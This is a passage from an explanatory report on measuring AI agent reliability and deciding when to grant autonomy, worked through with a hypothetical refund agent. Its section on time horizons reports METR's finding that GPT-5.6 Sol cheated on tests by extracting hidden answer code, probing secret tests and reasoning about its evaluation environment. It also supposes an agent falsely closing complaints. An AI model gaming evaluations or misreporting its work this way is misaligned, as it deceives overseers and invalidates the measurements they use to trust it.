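In medical software, for example, regulators can already authorise some changes in advance. Manufacturers want to keep improving devices that use AI, but a significant change can require a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA authorises them together with the device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) covers the first final guidance for AI software, issued in December 2024. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the August 2025 version.

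A predetermined change control plan has three parts: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can make later changes that are within the plan without another marketing application. The guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

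Feng and colleagues would have a developer return to the certifier after each change. The FDA's approach moves most of that work to the beginning, which has the advantage of making the manufacturer choose the test before it knows the result. The shop could write a similar plan on a single page. It might allow weekly edits to the product list in the agent's instructions, provided that the shop reruns the agent on 300 old complaints and a clerk approves any decisions that change. A new model or payment tool would fall outside the plan and send the agent back to an earlier stage.

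The comparison is limited because a plan works for changes that somebody can describe beforehand, such as retraining a scan reader on images from more hospitals. A plan is harder to write for a memory that grows in unpredictable ways, or for a model that an outside supplier updates on its own schedule. In those cases the shop can't describe the change in advance, but it can specify the test.

### Several agents at once

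Suppose a $40 vase arrives late and broken. The refund agent returns the $40, a customer-relations agent adds a $20 credit for the delay, and a delivery agent sends another $40 vase. Together they have spent $100 on one complaint, even though each agent followed its instructions, stayed within its limits, and would pass a test on its own.

The World Economic Forum's playbook says that a system can break the organisation's rules even when each of its parts is certified. Agents may wait for each other indefinitely, or keep reacting to each other without making progress. The playbook proposes that when one agent calls on another, the second should have only the permissions that both hold. This would stop the refund agent from closing an account by asking an accounts agent to do it. It wouldn't have helped with the vase, because no agent in that case used another's permissions. Shajari leaves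 this kind of combination to future work.

Certificates would help only a little. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers could use them to choose agents that work well together, since a team of agents that all wait for instructions would get nothing done, and a team of only fully autonomous agents would be hard to steer. But the three agents in the vase example could overspend with any mix of autonomy levels.

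The playbook's better suggestion is to authorise agents that work together as a single system. The shop would then test all three agents together on whole complaints and cap their combined spending on an order. It would also have to treat a change to any agent as a change to the system, so if each is updated once a month, the shop would have reason to retest three times a month. This works only for agents the shop controls. When its purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, the two may have different limits and approval rules, and the World Economic Forum offers no general method for resolving the conflict.

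## Which measurements show how reliably an agent works?

Suppose the shop tests its agent on 100 old complaints and the agent gets 90 right. Before deciding how much the agent may do alone, the shop still needs to know whether the same ten would fail if the test were repeated, whether a few typos in the complaints would have changed the result, whether the agent was less confident about the ten it got wrong, and how serious those failures were, since a badly worded letter does less harm than a payment to a stranger.

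*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a team at Princeton, measures four aspects of reliability separately: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The team found that engineers consider all four when they assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial processes. The paper divides the four aspects into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with 1 the best.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The other is the airline part of τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

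Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. It also did the tasks with reworded instructions, failing tools and data in unfamiliar formats. Afterwards it rated its own confidence, and GPT-4o searched the records for broken rules. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and the team set it to zero where the model allowed it. The remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding on busy servers, so the agents may be less consistent at ordinary temperature settings.

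### Consistency across repeated runs

Outcome consistency depends on p, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a given task:

- outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's probability of solving a task. A task counts as 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If two agents both have 50% accuracy, the one that always solves the same half of its tasks has a consistency of 1, and the one that solves every task half the time has a consistency of 0.

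The first agent is easier to deploy for some of the complaints, because a clerk can handle the ones it always fails on, as with the agent that always failed on one kind of complaint. But this works only if somebody can recognise those complaints beforehand, and a consistency of 1 doesn't guarantee that they have anything in common. It also doesn't guarantee any successes, since an agent that fails every task every time scores 1 on outcome consistency, though 0 on pass^k.

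Inconsistency can help reveal errors. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of being right on each complaint. The shop could run it twice before paying anything and give a clerk the cases where the two answers differ. If the runs are independent, the clerk sees about 18% of cases, and the agent gives the same wrong answer twice in at most 1%. Running the agent twice doesn't reveal a mistake it makes every time.

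The first preprint, in February 2026, divided the variance of each task's results by p(1 − p). When a result is simply right or wrong, p(1 − p) equals the variance, apart from a small correction for the number of runs. Every task with mixed results therefore got the same score, whether the agent solved it in one run out of five or in two. Readers pointed out a mistake in the calculation. The current formula divides by the largest possible variance, one quarter, which gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)².

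Five runs are also few for this purpose. If the shop estimates p from five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time will score about 0.2 on average instead of 0, because its runs will sometimes all come out the same way by luck.

The other three consistency metrics are about how the agent works:

- *Distribution of actions* compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs of a task.
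- *Sequence of actions* counts the edits needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's, divided by the length of the longer list.
- *Resource consistency* compares cost, time and tool calls between runs. For each, the tester divides the standard deviation by the mean, then averages the results and takes e to the power of minus that average. If the spread is half the mean, the score is e^(−0.5), or 0.61.

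Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, checks the rules, pays and writes a letter. In the next run, it pays before checking the rules. The mix of actions is identical, so the distribution score is 1. Turning one list of four actions into the other takes two edits, so the sequence score is 0.5. The sequence of actions matters here because a crash halfway through the second run would leave the shop with an unchecked payment.

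Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order, and their costs varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their attempts vary more.

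### Robustness to changed conditions

All three robustness metrics use the same ratio:

- robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, or 1 if that is smaller

An agent scores 0.9 whether its accuracy falls from 80% to 72% or from 20% to 18%, so the ratio means little without the accuracy figures. The score also stays at 1 if new wording breaks five tasks and fixes five others, because the changes cancel out.

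To measure *fault robustness*, the testers make tools time out or return errors. For *environment robustness*, they rename fields and rewrite dates and times without changing their meaning. For *prompt robustness*, they have GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five times the way people type, with abbreviations, typos and missing words.

Most models scored close to 1 on faults and changed formats in the airline tasks, and nearly as high on GAIA. But the fault test may be too easy. The testing software makes tool calls fail 20% of the time, but in the published pseudocode it then retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The agent would therefore see a failure in only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The researchers also say that their changes cover only some of what agents meet in practice.

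Rewording was a bigger problem. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* attributes the difference to the number of possible actions. An airline agent has few valid actions, so it often makes the same booking change even if it slightly misreads the request. An agent on the open web may start a different search and never recover. A refund agent, whose customers will all describe a broken vase differently, is closer to the airline case.

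### Whether the agent's confidence is any use

A shop might let its agent act alone when the agent is sure and have it ask a clerk when it is not. This works only if the agent is less confident on the cases it gets wrong, and the predictability metrics measure whether it is. After each task, the agent reviews its work and rates from 0 to 100 how likely the work is to be right.

*Calibration* compares these numbers with actual success rates. If an agent is 80% confident in a group of answers and gets 80% of them right, it is well calibrated for that group. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. The *Brier score* combines the two. With c for the agent's confidence on a task, as a fraction, and y for the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong):

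- Brier score = 1 − the average over all tasks of (c − y)²

Two hypothetical refund agents are both right 90% of the time. Agent A is 90% confident about every complaint. Its calibration score is a perfect 1, but its confidence doesn't help find the mistakes, and its Brier score is 0.91. Agent B is 95% confident when it is right and 30% confident when it is wrong. Its calibration score is slightly worse, at about 0.93, but its Brier score is better, at 0.99. The shop could catch all of agent B's errors by sending a clerk every complaint on which it is less than 50% confident.

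Real agents in this study were more like agent A. Calibration has improved in recent models, most clearly in Anthropic's. Discrimination improved somewhat on the airline tasks, but on GAIA it hardly changed, and it got worse in some of the newest models. On the airline tasks, every agent was still overconfident. For most of them, keeping only the most confident answers raised accuracy no more than keeping answers at random. The exceptions, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, did only modestly better than random.

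So the shop shouldn't rely on "ask when unsure" until it has tested its own agent. It should also ask for the confidence rating before paying a refund, whereas the Princeton team asked after the agent had finished. An agent may judge a proposed refund differently from a completed one, so we can't tell from the published results how well this would work.

### How bad the failures are

The two safety metrics separate how often an agent breaks a rule from how much harm results. *Compliance* is the share of tasks with no violation. *Harm severity* considers only the tasks that have one. It gives each of these tasks a weight for its worst violation (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium, 1 for high) and subtracts the average weight from 1. The overall score is:

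- safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

Suppose the refund agent breaks rules in four of 100 complaints, three times trivially and once by permanently closing the wrong customer's account. The weights add up to 1.75, so the safety score is 1 − 0.0175, or about 0.98. An agent with only seven trivial violations gets the same score because its weights also add up to 1.75, though most shops would much prefer that agent.

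The Princeton team reports safety separately from the overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because an average can hide a drop in safety. If safety counted for a quarter of the total, a fall from 0.97 to 0.77 would lower the total by only 0.05, and a better robustness score could hide it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) states that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. An average from a small test therefore mostly reflects the harmless ones. The paper also recommends measuring the whole course of a task, since an agent can reach the right result by a dangerous route.

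The newest models broke far fewer rules on the airline tasks, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation in every model was a wrong amount, such as refunding more than the customer had paid. The judge also checked whether agents verified the customer's identity, changed bookings without permission, or gave in to emotional appeals.

The severity weights are somewhat questionable. GPT-4o scored each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions put the exposure of personal data between 6 and 8. The formula turns that range into "medium", so showing one customer's details to another counts as half as bad as the worst failures. A shop could reasonably disagree and set its own weights in money, including the cost of losing the customer. It should also have people check a sample of the judge's decisions, which the researchers leave to future work. The tests didn't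 include deliberate attacks either, so a good score doesn't show that an agent can handle a customer who makes claims for orders that never existed.

### Has reliability improved?

Princeton University publishes scores for individual models. These are for two of Google's, released eleven months apart:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability | Safety, reported separately |
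|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, airline | 71.8% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, airline | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

On GAIA, the newer model made half as many errors, but its reliability rose only about a fifth of the way to a perfect score. The two improvements were closer on the airline tasks, where errors fell by about a third and reliability rose about a quarter of the way. The later Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about the same as 3.1 Pro, with 0.84 on GAIA and 0.86 on the airline tasks.

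Across all 15 models, the researchers found small improvements in reliability over two years, moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. The existence of a gap between gains in reliability and accuracy is more certain than its size. Fortune (2026), citing the February preprint, reported that reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on the general benchmark and one-seventh as fast on customer service. The one-seventh figure has been superseded, because customer service showed the larger gains after the formula was corrected and newer models were added. The team's own summary, *New Paper* (Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan), gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, which has also been superseded.

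That summary includes a section on why its conclusions might be wrong. One reason is that reliability would be perfect in about three years if the results kept improving in a straight line. Rabanser and colleagues don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Another reason is that reliability may stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, which they put at between 99.9% and 99.999% for high-stakes autonomous work. A shop that pays 200 small refunds a day might accept lower accuracy. At 99%, it would make two mistakes a day, and with a $50 cap on each refund they would cost at most $100 a day, however unpredictable they were.

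Measured reliability also depends heavily on the quality of the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictability rose from 0.56 to 0.78 when the team removed the faulty airline tasks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to the US standards institute, explains that an agent looks overconfident if it is confident and right but the answer key is wrong. A shop that uses its clerks' past decisions as the answer key will have the same problem, so a second clerk should check the cases where the agent disagrees with them.

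The results could also depend on the harness, since the team used only one per benchmark. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that rankings of agents vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge. For agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory, the paper would also add two dimensions, *recoverability* (roughly, whether the system can get back to a good state after an error) and *governability* (roughly, whether people can control it).

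Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. The Princeton team argues that this definition doesn't yet suit AI agents, because nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose agent will have to do. The objection is weaker for a refund agent. The shop has last year's complaints and knows roughly how common each kind is, so it can estimate the agent's failure rate on the shop's own work and also use the twelve metrics.

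### Time horizons, and what counts as a success

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how a model's success depends on the length of a task. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then works out the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, called its 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this length is the time a person would need, and the agent itself may run for much less or much more.

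The 80% time horizon is the task length at which a model would succeed four times in five. It is always shorter than the 50% horizon, by an amount that depends on how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon and 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon. If the odds halve each time a task doubles in length, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, or about 40 minutes. If they fall by only 37% with each doubling, it is an eighth, or about 20 minutes. (These 80% figures are illustrations, not METR's estimates for this model.) Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ by a factor of two at 80%, which reporting only the 50% figure would not show.

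Even an 80% success rate is far too low for an agent that pays refunds on its own. The 50% horizon is more useful for tracking what models can do at all than for deciding which tasks to give them.

The estimate also depends on what testers count as a success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and on another it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the secret tests. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

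| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so almost nothing limited the estimate from above. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It adds that the amount of cheating can depend on the exact wording of the instructions, and any cheating it failed to detect would have counted as success. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions.)

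METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is sensible when measuring reliability. If a shop measures its agent by the number of complaints it closes, the agent may learn to mark difficult complaints as resolved when they aren't. The shop should count each false closure as both a failure and a broken rule, because it does more harm than giving up and calling a clerk. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, which raises the separate problem of evaluation awareness.

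### A profile of the refund agent

Rabanser and colleagues advise companies to build tests around their own work. For the refund agent, this could mean testing each skill separately. The results below are invented. In this example, the shop tests each skill on 40 cases and runs each case five times, in a copy of its systems where no real money moves.

| Skill | Correct runs, of 200 | Cases with mixed results, of 40 | Worst failure | What the shop could do |
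|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the order | 199 | 1 | Tells a customer that a real order doesn't exist | Let the agent do it |
| Checking identity | 196 | 4 | Discusses an order with a stranger | Have software block access until the check succeeds |
| Applying the returns rules | 180 | 0 | Refuses a valid claim | Send gift-card orders to a clerk |
| Working out the amount | 180 | 14 | Refunds a whole order for one broken item | Have ordinary software calculate it |
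| Spotting repeated or invented claims | 130 | 10 | Pays for the same vase twice | Have a clerk read every claim from a customer who claimed recently |
| Coping with a failed tool | 190 | 5 | Pays again after a timeout | Have the billing system reject duplicate payments |
| Writing the letter | 198 | 2 | Promises an impossible delivery date | Let the agent do it, and read a sample |

The average is 91%, which does not show that the agent misses a third of the suspicious claims. It also does not show how the agent's mistakes differ between the returns rules and the amounts, because it is right in 180 of 200 runs on both. Its mistakes about the rules all come from four gift-card cases that it gets wrong in every run, so its outcome consistency there is 1 and a clerk can take those orders. Its mistakes about amounts are scattered over 14 cases. If eight of these failed once and six failed twice,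 the consistency is 0.73, and there is no obvious group of complaints to give to a clerk.

The shop should also score whole complaints, because refunding an honest customer requires the agent to find the order, check identity, apply the rules and get the amount right. The agent scores at least 90% on each of these tasks, but if failures are independent and the test cases are typical, it gets all four right only 79% of the time. If a clerk takes the gift-card orders and ordinary software calculates the amounts, the figure for the remaining complaints rises to over 97% with the same model.

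## How much evidence is enough to advance an agent?

Suppose the shop fixes the weaknesses found in testing, and its clerks then approve 250 of the agent's refunds in a row without changing any. The agent's observed failure rate is zero, but its true rate is almost certainly higher. Before the shop lets the agent pay refunds without approval, it needs to know how high the true rate could still be and how high a rate it can accept.

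### What a clean record rules out

If the agent fails on a proportion p of refunds, and one refund has no bearing on the next, its chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run that long would happen only 5% of the time:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for more than about 30 trials the limit is close to 3/n. If the run contains one failure, the formula needs a second term, because the failure could have come at any of n places:

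- (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The limit is then about 4.7/n.

| Refunds checked | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure | Time needed at 200 refunds a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% | Under an hour and a half |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | Just over a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.47% | 5 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% | 5 months |

It takes about 30,000 refunds without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000. A single failure raises each limit by more than half, and the shop would then need about 1,580 refunds in total to bring the limit back down to 0.3%. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same method to control programs that learn by trial and error, and notes that the number of trials grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

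The upper limit differs from the chance that the next refund fails, though the two are easy to confuse. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, a company paper about controlling what agents may do, discuss the common rule of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance of a failure on the eleventh action is one in 12, or 8.3%, far below the 25.9% limit. Taneja and Weber object to the rule because ten approvals can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time.

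### When review stops paying for itself

Suppose a review costs $2 of a clerk's time, a failure that nobody catches costs $500, and clerks catch 80% of failures. If the agent's failure rate is p, each review saves an average of 0.8 × $500 × p, or $400p. This equals the $2 cost when p is 0.5%, so below that rate the shop spends more on reviewing every refund than it saves. It takes three days to process 598 refunds, and if none of them fail, the upper limit on p falls to 0.5%.

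If a failure costs only $50, the break-even failure rate is 5% and 59 clean refunds are enough. If it costs $5,000, the shop needs 5,990 clean refunds. The evidence needed grows in proportion to the cost of a failure, so lowering the refund cap may be cheaper than testing for longer.

The 95% limit is somewhat cautious. A shop that initially treated every failure rate as equally likely, and cared only about its average costs, could stop reviewing after about 200 clean refunds, when the agent's expected failure rate falls to 0.5%. Continuing to 598 costs about $800 more, which seems reasonable for protection against promoting a bad agent.

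The shop should choose its acceptable failure rate before looking at the log, or it will be tempted to choose one that the agent has already met. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose the same order for regulation. A public authority would first set an acceptable probability of failure, which they regard as a value judgement, and a system would pass only if the upper limit on its failure rate was below that number. They criticise the EU's AI Act for requiring safety without giving a number. Their statistical tools measure a neural network's robustness to small random changes in its input, but not to deliberate attacks, so they wouldn't be enough for an agent that deals with customers.

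### When one failure could ruin the shop

Suppose the agent can also delete the customer database, at a cost of $5 million. The same calculation gives a break-even rate of one in two million. Supporting a rate that low would take about six million trials without a failure, or 82 years at 200 a day.

Average cost is also a poor guide. A shop that can survive ten thousand $500 losses spread over many years may close after a single $5 million loss. The shop may not know the average, either. If 999 of every 1,000 failures cost $100 each and the other costs $400,000, the average is about $500. A shop that has seen a dozen failures has probably seen only the $100 kind, so it would set its break-even rate at 2.5% instead of 0.5%.

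Risk also accumulates with each action. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a failure rate of 0.5% has a 99.3% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 unattended actions. A business can tolerate that if each failure costs $500, but not if a single failure would ruin it. Taneja and Weber's scheme never grants autonomy for 13 of its 33 classes of action, including destructive commands and changes to access rights, because "no clean record makes an unrecoverable action recoverable". But $50 refunds are also irreversible, so the same reasoning would exclude them, even though the shop can afford to get them wrong. A better reason is that the possible loss is so large that nobody could collect enough evidence to justify autonomy.

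Even when an agent fails every test of a dangerous ability, the risk over many attempts depends on how much progress it loses after each failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four milestones and an agent that fails all ten test attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results support the claim, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only ten attempts.

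### When 1,000 refunds are worth less than 1,000 trials

The formulas assume that the trials are independent. The shop's 1,000 refunds might have come from 50 damaged deliveries, each of which led to 20 nearly identical complaints. If the agent gets each delivery's complaints either all right or all wrong, the shop has only 50 independent trials, and its upper limit rises from 0.3% to 5.8%. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out the same problem in robotics, where trials may share equipment and operators. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) addresses it by separately modelling the chance that a run fails and the chance that it fails when the previous run did.

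Future cases also have to resemble the old ones. If gift-card orders make up 1% of complaints, a run of 598 will contain about six of them, and six clean cases are consistent with a gift-card failure rate as high as 39%. A log from the spring contains no evidence about the Christmas rush. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the link between test and deployment the *transport assumption*, which their test results can't confirm. The shop can at least compare each month's mix of complaints with the mix in its log.

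The evidence also depends on someone noticing the failures. The break-even example overlooked this by assuming that clerks catch only 80% of failures but counting every approved refund as a success. If nobody discovers the missed failures later, a true failure rate of 0.5% appears as 0.4% in the log, and the shop needs about 750 clean refunds instead of 598. Taneja and Weber raise a broader worry. The log measures how often things go wrong with a reviewer present, and they know of no way to work out from the log alone how often things would go wrong without one, which is what the shop wants to know. If a second clerk rechecked a sample of approvals, the shop could at least estimate how many failures the first clerk misses.

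### Checking until the agent passes

The 5% error rate holds only if the shop decides in advance how many refunds to examine. An agent whose true failure rate is 0.5% has a 5% chance of handling 598 refunds without a failure. If the shop starts a new test each time the agent fails one, the agent has a 40% chance of passing within ten tests, even if it hasn't improved.

The promotion rule in Taneja and Weber's paper lets an agent retry without limit. It counts consecutive clean approvals, goes back to zero after a rejection, and promotes the agent when the count reaches the target. By their formula, an agent that fails 0.5% of the time needs 3,807 approvals on average to reach 598 in a row. They present this as the reviewing time required. But at 200 refunds a day, that agent would be promoted in about 19 days on average, even though it would fail a single test of 598 refunds 95% of the time,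 and a much worse agent would also pass given enough time.

A *sequential test* allows the shop to check after every refund and still keep its error rate. Suppose the shop wants to tell a good agent, which fails once in 1,000 refunds, from a bad one, which fails five times in 1,000. It can keep a score as follows:

1. The agent starts with a score of 1.
2. After each clean refund, the shop multiplies the score by 0.999/0.995, because the good agent is slightly more likely to get a refund right.
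3. After each failure, it multiplies the score by 0.001/0.005, or one fifth.
4. It promotes the agent if the score reaches 20.

For the bad agent, this is a fair game, because the expected score after the next refund always equals the current score. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. So the bad agent has at most a 5% chance of being promoted, however often the shop checks the score, and a worse agent has no better chance.

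With no failures, promotion takes 747 refunds, and each failure adds about 400. The good agent needs about 1,250 on average, compared with about 820 under the rule that resets to zero. The extra reviews give the shop an error rate it can rely on. Sequential tests can also take fewer trials than a test of fixed length. *Physical AI* describes one that compares robot control programs over 10 to 50 trials and needs up to 32% fewer trials for the same accuracy.

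Testing several skills at once causes a similar problem. If all seven skills in the refund agent's profile had a true failure rate of 0.5%, and the shop tested each one separately on 598 cases, there would be a 30% chance that at least one passed. The shop can correct for this by dividing the 5% among the seven tests, but each skill then needs about 990 clean cases.

### Cars and aircraft

The best-known calculation of this kind is about driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves against that rate and against the rates for injuries and crashes:

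| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

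A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

The 275 million figure comes from the zero-failure formula, and it is the smallest in its column because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Even a car 20% safer than human drivers has only a 9% chance of going 275 million miles without a death. Similarly, a refund agent with a true failure rate of 0.4% has only a 9% chance of passing the shop's test for 0.5%, so a failed test doesn't show that an agent is bad.

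Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish the safety of self-driving cars by test-driving alone before selling them. They recommended other test methods, pilot schemes, and regulations that change as evidence arrives. Harms more common than death could be measured much sooner. Waymo (2023) claimed an 85% lower rate of injury-causing crashes than human drivers after seven million driverless miles. But human drivers would cause only about 0.08 deaths over that distance, so a record of no deaths would have been very weak evidence that the cars were less deadly.

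Some aircraft systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed why no feasible test can establish this for complex software. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is:

- t₀ / (t₀ + t)

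A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. To expect an even chance of a billion hours without failure, an observer would first have to watch the system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this. In one military control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, because the common faults showed up first and the remaining ones were rare. Any fix may also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the system for a long time again. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining testing with good development methods, mathematical proofs and the records of similar products helps, but not enough.

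Other writers have often credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, beyond which nobody can validate software. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny this, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. An agent that issues ordinary refunds needs far less reliability than would test this limit, but one that can delete the customer database may well need reliability close to it.

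### Using what the shop already knows

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) uses this knowledge through *conservative Bayesian inference*. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate before the test begins. The conservative version needs only a partial belief. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, it then uses the full set of probabilities that gives the most pessimistic answer among those that fit the belief.

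Suppose earlier tests have made the shop 90% confident that its agent's failure rate is at most 0.1%. The most pessimistic assumption is that the rate is exactly 0.1% with a probability of 90% and just above 0.5% otherwise. After n clean refunds, the odds that the rate is no more than 0.5% are:

- (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.999 / 0.995)ⁿ

If the shop is 90% confident at the start, the odds reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, after 187 refunds instead of 598. If it starts at only 50%, it needs 734, which is more than the 598 it would need if it ignored its earlier knowledge. The method therefore saves work only if the earlier evidence is good, and a seller's test in a different harness would hardly justify starting at 90%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that strong prior confidence could reduce the test mileage for driverless cars to a feasible level, but that all the test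 miles must be on the same version of the software.

A clean record is better evidence about the near future than about the distant future. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, with refunds in place of hours, 1,000 clean refunds give a 91% chance that the next 100 will also be clean, but only a 9% chance that the next 10,000 will be. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a way to stage deployment with this in mind, called *confidence bootstrapping*. The operator uses past safe operation to justify a limited period of further operation, and the evidence from that period justifies another. This suits the shop, which can approve a week of unattended refunds without deciding whether to trust the agent permanently.

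### Near misses and simulation

Events that are more common than the failure itself can also supply evidence. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list reply to the RAND report, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Driverless cars still have seat belts and air bags, so a crash should be no more likely to kill than one in a human-driven car. On that basis, about a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year.

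The refund agent might pay the wrong customer very rarely but open the wrong customer's record more often. If one in 50 of those record errors leads to a wrong payment, 598 refunds without a record error would put the upper limit for wrong payments at 0.01%. Testing for wrong payments directly would take 30,000 refunds without one. The shop has to estimate the one-in-50 ratio, however, and a ratio measured on human clerks may be wrong for an agent that doesn't check unfamiliar names before paying.

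Simulation allows many more trials. The shop could invent 30,000 complaints and run them over a weekend. Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long tests practical, but they point out that the doubt is then about the test software and whatever decides which answers are right. If an automatic checker overlooks half of the wrong refunds, 30,000 simulated successes support a limit of 0.02% instead of 0.01%. If it overlooks every wrong refund of one kind, they support no limit for that kind. Invented customers may also be more honest than real ones.

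### Safety cases

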